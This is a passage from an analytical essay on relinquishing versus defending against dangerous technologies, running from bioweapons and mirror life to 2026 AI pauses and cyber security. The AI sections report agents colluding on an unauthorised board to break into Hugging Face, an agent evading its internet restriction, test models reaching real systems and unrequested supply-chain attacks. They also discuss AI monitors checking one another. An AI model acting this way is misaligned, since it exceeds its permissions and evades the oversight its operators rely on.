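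Kurzweil also favoured the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. Replicators built this way receive their instructions from a secure central computer instead of carrying their own, and they stop copying themselves when the transmissions stop. Living cells cannot work like this because they carry their instructions in their DNA. However, anyone who took over the central computer would control all the machines.

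Following these rules requires little sacrifice. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that a medical device would be simpler, smaller and more efficient if it did not have to copy itself. A factory could make such devices, and a doctor could inject them and remove them after treatment. In 2004, after Drexler and Phoenix argued for fixed factories, the Foresight Institute revised its guidelines to say that manufacturing systems should not use self-replicating machines at all.

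This is a more practical proposal than Joy's, because it forbids a product and leaves people free to study the subject. But nobody could build the forbidden machines in 2000, and nobody can now, so people have never had much temptation to break the rules. The rules also restrain only those who want to obey them. Jacobstein admits that determined terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build a replicator that could spread in nature. Max More said that less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment, so he wanted open societies to speed up their own research. His complaint that Joy's plan would disarm the responsible therefore also applies, to some degree, to Kurzweil's.

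### Biological weapons after the ban

The Soviet government signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines, did much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could prove little until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

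Eight years after that admission, Joy's essay called the abandonment of these weapons a "shining example" without mentioning the Soviet programme. Jacobstein discusses the programme and notes that the treaty "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry".

This case weakens Joy's argument less than it might seem. The Soviet Union cheated for nearly twenty years, on a scale that More might have thought too implausible for a hypothetical example, yet the United States came to no known harm by disarming. It had given up very little, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The known victims of the Soviet weapons were Soviet citizens, much as one would have expected from the American reasoning of 1969. But the Soviet program stayed hidden because nobody had the right to inspect it, and it left behind thousands of people who knew how to make the weapons.

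### Asilomar and the edited children

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, the same idea as Foresight's artificial vitamins. The American government turned the recommendations into rules the next year, and relaxed them as the dangers proved smaller than feared.

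The Foresight Institute cites those rules as a successful precedent, and reports that privately funded laboratories voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review. But Asilomar mostly delayed research, for about seven months, and few scientists had to give up anything for good. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and there was hardly any industry yet to lose profits. Genentech, the first major company in the field, opened in 1976.

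Germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on to descendants, is a harder test because some parents may want it. Kaczynski predicted in 1995 that no code of ethics would keep human genetic engineering to a minor role for long, because most people would see many of its uses as obviously good. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 agreed that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients yet. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

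He Jiankui's experiment shows how easily one person can break a rule that nearly everyone else accepts. Yet it did not lead many others to do the same, and dozens of countries still forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Parents who carry a serious inherited disease can usually avoid passing it on by having doctors test their embryos, so most of them lose little under the ban. That could change if editing became a reliable way to make children healthier or cleverer than their parents. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Kaczynski's prediction has not come true so far, but people have barely begun to face the temptation he described.

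### Mirror life

The closest example of the relinquishment Joy wanted began in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists argued that immune systems might not recognise it and that the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it, so it could infect people, animals and plants across much of the earth. They recommended that nobody create such an organism unless convincing evidence showed it would be safe, and that nobody fund attempts to create one.

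The scientists who proposed that no one build a mirror organism thought that doing so would take at least another ten years. Some had been working towards it, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave the project up. Her decision is close to Joy's picture of scientists who refuse dangerous work for reasons of conscience. The proposal is also fine-grained in Kurzweil's sense, because it would allow research on separate mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

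The main difficulty is deciding how early to stop the research. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help chemists manufacture mirror-image drugs, but it would also be an important step towards a complete mirror cell. Banning the mirror ribosome would mean giving up a useful tool, while banning only the finished organism would let researchers solve every other problem and leave the last step to somebody reckless. Kaczynski's claim that the good and bad parts of technology are inseparable is false of mirror life as a whole, but it becomes more plausible as the research approaches a living cell.

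### What made restraint hold

Four cases are too few to establish a law, but they suggest that people keep rules against a technology most readily when they give up little by doing so. The United States had other weapons, parents had embryo tests, and no company was yet making money from mirror bacteria. That is also why Joy was right to want people to act early, before careers and profits depended on the work.

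The success of these bans also depended partly on how easily violations could be detected. A gene-edited child is hard to hide once the scientist responsible seeks publicity, whereas the Soviet government could disguise a weapons plant as a vaccine factory. The contrast is clearest between the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, because only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

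The number of violations the world can survive also matters. He Jiankui put three children at risk when he edited human embryos, but the rule against such editing remained in place. The world might not survive a single violation of a rule against mirror bacteria. So a ban that is broken only occasionally might not be enough against the dangers that most justify relinquishment.

AI is a difficult case by these standards. Companies expect enormous profits from it, governments expect military power, and the same model can write a poem, find a drug or break into a bank. A ban might also have to prevent every violation, if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. The main advantage is that training the most powerful models is hard to hide, because it takes huge data centres full of scarce chips. It may become easier to hide as researchers learn to train powerful models with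 fewer chips.

### Calls to stop AI

A pause ends on a set date or when the people who began it decide to resume, whereas relinquishment continues forever or until somebody shows that it is no longer needed. The best-known appeal was only for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories, in an open letter, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading company stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July, which illustrates More's objection.

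In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a remedy much closer to Joy's. They want a treaty that puts powerful AI chips under international supervision, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient methods, because it would let someone build a superintelligence with fewer chips. If a country persisted in building a forbidden data centre, they would have other countries destroy it, even at the risk of war.

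This is full relinquishment, including the limits on knowledge. It would intrude far less on private life than Bostrom's Panopticon, since very few people have nine such chips at home. But governments would have to police computer scientists' publications, and a mistaken accusation could start a war. Whether the proposal is reasonable depends mostly on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put the danger at 1 percent would probably find the risk of war harder to accept.

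The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. This relinquishment is conditional and fairly fine-grained, because it leaves the rest of AI alone. Its weakness is that developers, unlike a chemist assembling a mirror cell, may not know that they are building something prohibited, since they often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

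### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access, and the company paused further work with its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

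These pauses are delays, since each company chose what to stop and would itself decide when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of its additional safeguards. The pauses are evidence against the claim that competitors can never risk stopping. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would hold back for years while its rivals continued, because the longest pause that has ended lasted only weeks.

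Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, also proposes delay. It calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace is harder, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

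The American government has refused to impose a slowdown. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, but neither has agreed to give anything up.

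### Joy's later views

Joy has said little in public about relinquishing AI in recent years. Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* describes a talk he gave some years after his essay, in which he urged people to proceed with caution because they cannot pick the future but can steer it. Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself* excerpts a later interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked him whether AI threatened humanity. Joy replied that "the really dangerous nanotech is genetic", which fits the concern about engineered plagues in his essay and is close to what the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria now fear.

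In a more recent talk at Berkeley, Joy covered computing from 1975 to 2025. The abstract, in Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, mentions managing technology and the future of AI but not relinquishment. It describes him as an investor in an AI company and an unpaid adviser to it. He may have changed his mind, or he may think this company's work is safe. In 2000 he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop working on software if he came to believe it was making the world more dangerous.

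## The reply that defences can keep pace

Most transhumanists who took Joy's dangers seriously expected more technology to provide protection. People have developed vaccines against disease and locks against burglars, and perhaps they could also develop defences against engineered plagues and runaway machines. In *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (The Kurzweil Library, 2003), Kurzweil said that defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers". He also called this a race, so the defences could presumably fall behind.

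### Drexler's active shields

Drexler proposed the most ambitious defence in 1986, in *Engines of Creation*. He admits that the attacker has an advantage, because a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The defences would also require assemblers, which would make dangerous replicators possible too. Drexler therefore expects a period of danger and suggests ways to get through it.

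The "leading force", his term for whoever first builds assemblers, would give the public only limited ones that make a fixed range of products. Researchers would run experiments inside sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb, each with a working space no wider than a human hair. Information could get out, but any attempt to open the laboratory would set off a tiny charge that burned everything inside. Engineers and hobbyists could invent replicators and defences and set them against one another without endangering anyone.

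They would use these contests to develop an active shield, a population of tiny machines that hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. Drexler calls it active to distinguish it from a fixed wall, which an intelligent enemy could breach. He thinks such a defence could win because living things have survived a billion-year arms race with microbes, and because defenders have prepared positions and stockpiles. He also hopes for a head start, since if automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, they could do a million years of ordinary design work in one year.

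But Drexler says the outcome would be hard to predict if several powers with assemblers competed openly. He expects the leading force to use its temporary military advantage to stop anyone from catching up. The shield would then face only attacks prepared in secret. The plan therefore seems to need something close to Bostrom's singleton, and Drexler warns that an oppressive state with this technology might kill large numbers of its own people.

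Bostrom raised other doubts in August 1997, in a post to the extropians' list titled *Re: Goo prophylaxis*. He agreed that biology gave some hope, but pointed out that a shield would face designed parasites rather than the evolved ones that immune systems face. He thought this might not matter, since people would design the defence too. He was less sure what would happen if attackers introduced chemical reactions that no organism had ever encountered.

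### Whether a shield would be safe, and in time

Joy thought Drexler's shield would be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on the plan to shield America from Soviet missiles. Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that developing it would also produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles.

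Something like Joy's autoimmune disease has already happened to computers. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The software could do so much harm because it needed deep access to the computers to protect them, and a shield for the biosphere would need similar access to living things.

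Kurzweil largely accepts the point. In the worst case he describes, nanobots first spread through the biosphere in numbers too small to notice, then all begin to multiply where they are. Kurzweil (2006) estimates they could then destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes, so a defence would have to be in place beforehand. He admits that installing a self-copying immune system would look exactly like the first stage of such an attack, and says only that people must take steps to make sure it is friendly.

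This is also hard to reconcile with the fine-grained relinquishment he recommended. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* reports that over dinner he called the move away from self-replicating assemblers largely political, and said people would still need them for defence. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the active shield "seemingly suicidal", but found it hard to think of anything better.

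Joy's other objection was that the new technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields in time. He was too pessimistic about the time available for nanotechnology, since the replicators he feared still do not exist, but nobody has built a shield against them either. Engineered disease is more urgent, and how quickly people can develop a defence against it depends partly on rules that can be changed.

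### What computer viruses can teach

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep pace is the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Viruses did become more sophisticated, but security companies learned to counter new ones within hours or days. In 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage at well under a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks, though he didn't show how he had calculated this.

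Kurzweil (2006) attributes much of the success of antivirus software to the lack of regulation. Nobody certifies programmers or approves antivirus products, so defenders can use the same tools as attackers and move just as fast. In a piece for Edge, he contrasts this with medicine, where scientists may wait years for the American drug regulator to approve a treatment, while a terrorist can release a disease without approval. He also thinks the public overreacts when a patient dies in a trial and ignores the many who die because a treatment is late.

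The Covid pandemic partly supports him. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the regulator did not authorise it until December, by which time more than 1.5 million people had died. Much of the delay came from trials, but trials were also how researchers learned which vaccines worked well. The German company CureVac used similar technology, and its vaccine proved only 48 percent effective. A faster system would have saved lives only if it could still detect such differences.

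The analogy has a bigger weakness, because people can restore a computer from a copy but cannot bring back a dead population. In 2017 the NotPetya attack wiped tens of thousands of machines at the shipping company Maersk. The company rebuilt its network with the help of one surviving server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it. Security companies have also learned from thousands of attacks that did limited damage, and people might get no such practice before a plague that killed nearly everyone.

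Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He replied that people release computer viruses more readily because the viruses seldom kill anyone, and that a lethal threat would draw a far stronger response. Both points are reasonable. But most people who write malicious software want money and need their victims' computers to keep working, while someone like the avenger in Herbert's novel would want to kill. A strong response would also be of little use if it came only after an attack that left few people able to respond.

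Kurzweil sometimes argued for preparing defences in advance. The Kurzweil Library's *Gingrich and Kurzweil* reports that he and the politician Newt Gingrich agreed that antiviral technology had to arrive before engineered viruses. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil called for a much higher priority for such defences.

### More's case that open societies must lead

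More also favoured speed because attackers would not wait. In his Extropy Institute essay, he argued that people could defend themselves against attacks and accidents originating outside their influence only if they had the most advanced knowledge. He wanted open societies to study defences against nanotechnology, learn to decode and disable engineered germs more quickly, and think harder about limiting runaway AI.

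A lead is useful because it gives a country time to test its inventions. A country three years ahead can spend two years on testing and still be ahead. Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead for this reason, since he feared they would panic if they thought they were losing. But a country that develops technology as fast as it can won't use its lead to be careful.

A lead may also be brief. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of stolen designs. Open societies publish much of their research, so others may not have to steal it. More's policy works best for knowledge that helps defenders more than attackers, such as how to make a vaccine quickly. It could backfire for knowledge equally useful to both, because it would make an attack possible sooner.

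### Differential technological development

In his 2002 catalogue of existential risks, Bostrom gave the name "differential technological development" to the policy of trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology that was feasible and profitable, but he thought people could affect the order in which technologies arrived. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it. Drexler had already argued for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until people were prepared.

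Suppose researchers expect an attack technology in year 10 and its defence in year 14. People would be exposed for four years. If each of those years carried an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 34 percent.

| Policy | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Exposed years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 34% |
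| Delay the attack by two years | Year 12 | Year 14 | 2 | 19% |
| Advance the defence by two years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 19% |
| Do both | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Advance everything by two years | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 | 34% |

Plain acceleration leaves people exposed for just as long and makes the danger come sooner. Permanent relinquishment would leave nobody exposed. But if a ban on the whole field also stopped work on the defence, and somebody broke the ban in year 30, people might be exposed for the full 14 years needed to develop the defence. Differential development only has to delay the danger until the defence is ready.

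The table treats the dates of the attack and the defence as independent, but often they aren't. If defenders need to study an attack for four years before they can stop it, delaying the attack to year 12 also delays the defence to year 16, and the period without a defence is no shorter. Drexler's sealed laboratories were meant to solve this problem by letting defenders study a threat before anyone else had it. Some virologists have defended making dangerous viruses more infectious on similar grounds, but a virus can escape from an ordinary laboratory.

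Some defences don't depend on knowing the attack in advance. Air filters, for example, would remove a new virus as well as an old one. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), add that people can make a risky technology safer or find a less dangerous substitute that does the same job. These options make the policy more practical, because a company will be more willing to give up a risky method if it can sell something else.

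### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a broader programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was answering the investor Marc Andreessen and the "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who wanted nearly all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

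Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that delaying technology is usually harmful, but he thinks many of their assumptions don't hold for AI. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without putting anyone in charge of everyone's safety. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of diseases, software mathematically proved to be free of certain errors, and systems that help readers judge disputed claims. He argues that freedom does well where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it from larger neighbours.

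This reply is an attractive answer to Bostrom's Panopticon because an air filter protects people without surveillance. But the reply works only if a good enough defence exists. In the world Bostrom imagined, where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, there might be no decentralised way to protect a city.

People who expect superintelligence soon object instead that defences take too long to spread. Buildings last for decades, and most owners will not replace their ventilation in three years. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin accepted that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, accelerating the good technologies was not enough and people might also need to slow the dangerous ones. He preferred to start by making companies and users legally liable for harm. As a fallback, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by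 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The chips in large data centres would stop unless several international bodies renewed their permission each week.

An accelerationist could fairly object that this gives a few officials great power over a technology that was supposed to stay decentralised. Buterin tries to limit that power by making the permission apply to every chip or to none, so the officials could not favour one country, though they could still threaten to withhold it from everyone.

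*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, made the dispute more concrete. In one of its endings, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with diseases that spread quietly and become lethal on a signal. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* that the story gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. If AI could cure most diseases by then, he argued, people should also have much better sensors, filters and medicines. This is a good criticism, but people in the story trust that same AI to run their economy, so they might well let it design these defences too, and it could sabotage them.

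### How the balance changes with scale

Political scientists have long asked whether particular weapons favour attack or defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe instead asked what happens when both sides invest more in the same technology. They found that increased investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army cannot guard all of a long border, so an invader can go through a gap. As both armies grow, the invader can at first do more damage, but eventually the defender has enough soldiers to close the gaps.

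They thought the search for software flaws might follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find any given one. The defenders fix every flaw they find, so the attackers can use only the flaws they find that the defenders have missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
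|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

Better tools help attackers until each side finds about half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. So AI could make software less safe this year and much safer later. The difficulty is getting through the period around the halfway point, when attackers have the greatest advantage.

Defenders also have to install their fixes. If each side finds 99 percent of the flaws but a hospital installs only half of the fixes, attackers can still use about half of the flaws there. In the models that Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson present in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), finding flaws faster could help attackers more than defenders, and installing fixes faster could matter more than writing them faster.

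Toby Shevlane and Dafoe warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) against applying the customs of computer security to other fields. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can fix it, but publishing a weakness in the human immune system might help only attackers, since nobody can quickly improve everyone's immune system. For diseases, defenders may therefore never reach the later part of the curve unless people develop general protections.

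### The cyber evidence of 2026

AI now helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, so computer security offers a direct test of whether defences can keep pace. Attackers had begun to benefit by November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

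Defenders made a major gain in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic at first gave access only to companies and volunteer groups that maintain important software, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. But it said at the time that more than 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been fixed. AI had made finding flaws much faster than fixing them, as Lohn and Jackson had feared.

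OpenAI has adopted a similar policy. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, and by September it had placed GPT-6 Astra in its top category, "Critical". Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders later.

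Giving defenders access first is differential technological development on a short timescale. If attackers get an equally capable model six months after defenders do, a browser maker that fixes its flaws and updates its users within three months is safe from those flaws. A hospital that updates its machines once a year may be exposed for six months, and one whose supplier has gone out of business may be exposed permanently. The policy helps large technology companies more than organisations that depend on old software.

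Joy's worry that developing a defence could be as dangerous as the threat also looks more serious now. Companies test their models' ability to attack partly to guard against it, and some of those tests have caused real attacks. OpenAI's agents were taking such a test when they broke into Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that badly configured tests had also let Anthropic's models reach real systems. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

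The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out unrequested simulated attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, by tampering with software that others would install. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. Defenders who use such a model therefore also have to guard against the model itself.

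None of this shows which side has gained more overall. The networks still work, so Kurzweil's forecast has held up so far. But the gap between finding flaws and fixing them is a bad sign for the next few years.

### When the defence is the danger

Kurzweil recognised in 2006 that his argument fails for superintelligence. He said a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it faces, so nanotechnology could protect people from engineered diseases, and intelligent machines could protect them from nanotechnology. But if a system more intelligent than people were bent on destroying them, people could do little to stop it. He proposed building AI within an open, democratic society and merging with it, so that it would share human values. He admitted that this was not foolproof.

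A year earlier, in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had complained that Kurzweil described in detail defences against genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not against AI.

Kurzweil (2024), in *The singularity is nearer*, leaves the dangers of technology until "Peril", the seventh of eight chapters. Honigmann, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, reports that it lists nuclear war, new biological threats, grey goo and runaway AI, and that Kurzweil is "cautiously optimistic". Kurzweil thinks AI will make such problems easier to solve, and wants its powers shared equally so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole.

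Reviewers found this too brief or too hopeful. *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, a review on LessWrong, objects mostly to what he left out. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, writes that he neglects the ethical, social and existential dilemmas. Another review, excerpted in *New Book*, quotes his assurance that "society will adapt" and says such optimism can become fatalism. Society may well adapt to technologies that leave it time to do so, but not to a machine that could win before anyone had adapted to it, which is the case Kurzweil himself described in 2006.

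Bostrom's reasoning in 2002 shows the difficulty more clearly. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could quickly design defences against dangerous replicators, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. He saw superintelligence as both a grave danger and the best protection against other dangers. In the worked example, a single machine would be both the attack and the defence, so the two would arrive in the same year.

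People might still use some AI systems to guard against others. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler hoped AI systems would check and balance one another as the branches of a government do. He insisted that a backup helps only if it is independent, and recommended building systems to different designs. If three independent AI guards each missed one dangerous plan in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand, but three guards with the same blind spot would all miss one in ten.

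The attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that defences can keep pace. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents came from one company, and rival companies' systems might behave more independently. But the companies train their models on much of the same material and by similar methods. A guard would also have to be roughly as capable as the system it was watching. Drexler himself thought that with advanced AI, being even a day behind could be fatal.

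Research on AI alignment is probably the nearest thing to a defence that people can develop first, but it's hard to speed up even this protection without also speeding up the danger. In the years before ChatGPT, researchers concerned with safety helped develop a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, so that the models would do what people wanted. This made the models better behaved but also far more useful, and companies then spent much more on building stronger ones.

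## The reply that delay costs lives

People go on dying while researchers work on defences, and Max More based half of his reply to Joy, an Extropy Institute essay, on this point. He argued that relinquishment was unworkable, and also "ethically appalling" because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure.

### Extinction one person at a time

More wrote that he too worried about the extinction of human beings, but that he saw it happening every day, one by one. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction", which people excuse as natural because it has always been with them. He predicted that later generations would wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never demanded faster research on ageing. His argument goes roughly like this:

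1. Death from disease or old age is as bad for the person who dies as death in a catastrophe.
2. The technologies Joy wants to give up could prevent many such deaths.
3. Giving them up would therefore let people die who might have lived.
4. Anyone who proposes relinquishment must count those deaths as part of its cost.

This is a good argument for counting the deaths, but calling them "extinction" is misleading. When a woman dies of old age, her children, her language and her work usually outlast her, but none of them would if everyone died at once. People who care about such things have a reason to fear extinction that does not depend on the number of deaths.

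The claim that the technologies would save lives was partly a forecast. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight when More wrote, and doctors can now treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's genes. But nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people, the benefit he cared about most.

More also accused those who would hold back of "complicity" in these deaths. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save him. A government that banned a finished cure would be doing something close to killing, because it would be stopping a doctor from treating her patient. It is harder to blame a government for banning research that might have led to a cure in forty years, or to nothing.

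### The comparison with Pascal

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on the existence of God, because a believer gives up little and may gain eternity in heaven, while an unbeliever risks eternal damnation. More thought Joy had made the same kind of argument, with extinction in place of Hell and relinquishment in place of belief as the precaution. He said Joy, like Pascal, "loads the dice" by making the precaution seem to require almost no sacrifice and by assuming that it would work.

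The comparison with Pascal's wager is only partly fair. Pascal's stakes were infinite, so even a tiny chance that God existed would have settled the matter. Joy thought extinction was a real and fairly large risk, and More admits that it would not be as bad as eternity in Hell. Joy's argument is closer to the case for insuring a house against fire, which depends partly on the price of the insurance. Joy acknowledged in his essay that the technologies could lengthen people's lives significantly, but he never weighed the years that would be lost by giving them up against the danger.

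### The proactionary principle

In 2004 the Extropy Institute held a "Vital Progress Summit", whose keynote participants included Kurzweil, Freitas and Christine Peterson. Out of its discussions came a general rule for judging new technologies. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, argued that people must weigh the costs of restricting a technology as seriously as the costs of allowing it. His first draft had seven clauses. The version of July 2005, also called *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), promises nine but lists ten:

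| Clause | What decision makers should do |
|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Make those who want a restriction prove that it is needed |
| Objectivity | Use structured forecasts and disinterested experts, not public emotion |
| Comprehensiveness | Consider every reasonable option, and count lost opportunities |
| Openness | Hear from everyone who may be affected |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary |
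| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones |
| Symmetry | Treat natural risks like technological ones |
| Proportionality | Restrict only what is both likely enough and harmful enough |
| Priorities | Put people before other species, and immediate threats before distant ones |
| Renewal | Set a date for looking at the decision again |

In a November email to the extropians' list, More (2005) said he meant his proactionary principle to replace the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain. The precautionary principle has no single wording. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, issued by a group of environmentalists and scholars in 1998, is stricter. It omits the word "serious" and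 the concern with cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

More argues that people who follow the precautionary principle imagine the worst result of acting and assume that doing nothing is safe. He says they worry about synthetic chemicals but neglect natural ones, and forget that restrictions can make a country poorer and so less healthy. If earlier generations had applied the principle widely, he says, there would be no X-rays, electricity or chlorinated water. This is a reasonable criticism of the Wingspread statement but a much weaker one of the Rio declaration, because officials can't choose cost-effective measures without considering costs.

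The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the precautionary principle "deeply incoherent" because precautions create risks too, as Holbrook and Briggle (2013) report in *Knowing and acting*. In the case of the slow drug approvals that Kurzweil criticised, the principle seems to forbid both approving a drug early and making patients wait for it.

More's principle deals poorly with extinction. He wants people to learn by acting, and to deal with bad effects through compensation and repair instead of prohibition. That may work for a pesticide, but after an extinction nobody would be left to learn or be compensated. The triage clause would also rank superintelligence near the bottom, since its danger will remain hypothetical until somebody builds one. He gives irreversible harms priority over passing ones, but he also gives more certain threats priority over less certain ones. Extinction is both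 irreversible and uncertain, and he doesn't explain how to weigh one priority against the other.

More complains that his opponents shift the burden of proof unfairly, but his own first clause shifts it onto them. Where the burden falls matters most when neither side can prove its case, because the side that has to provide the proof will lose. For example, AI companies cannot prove that a superintelligence would be safe, and their critics cannot prove that it would be deadly.

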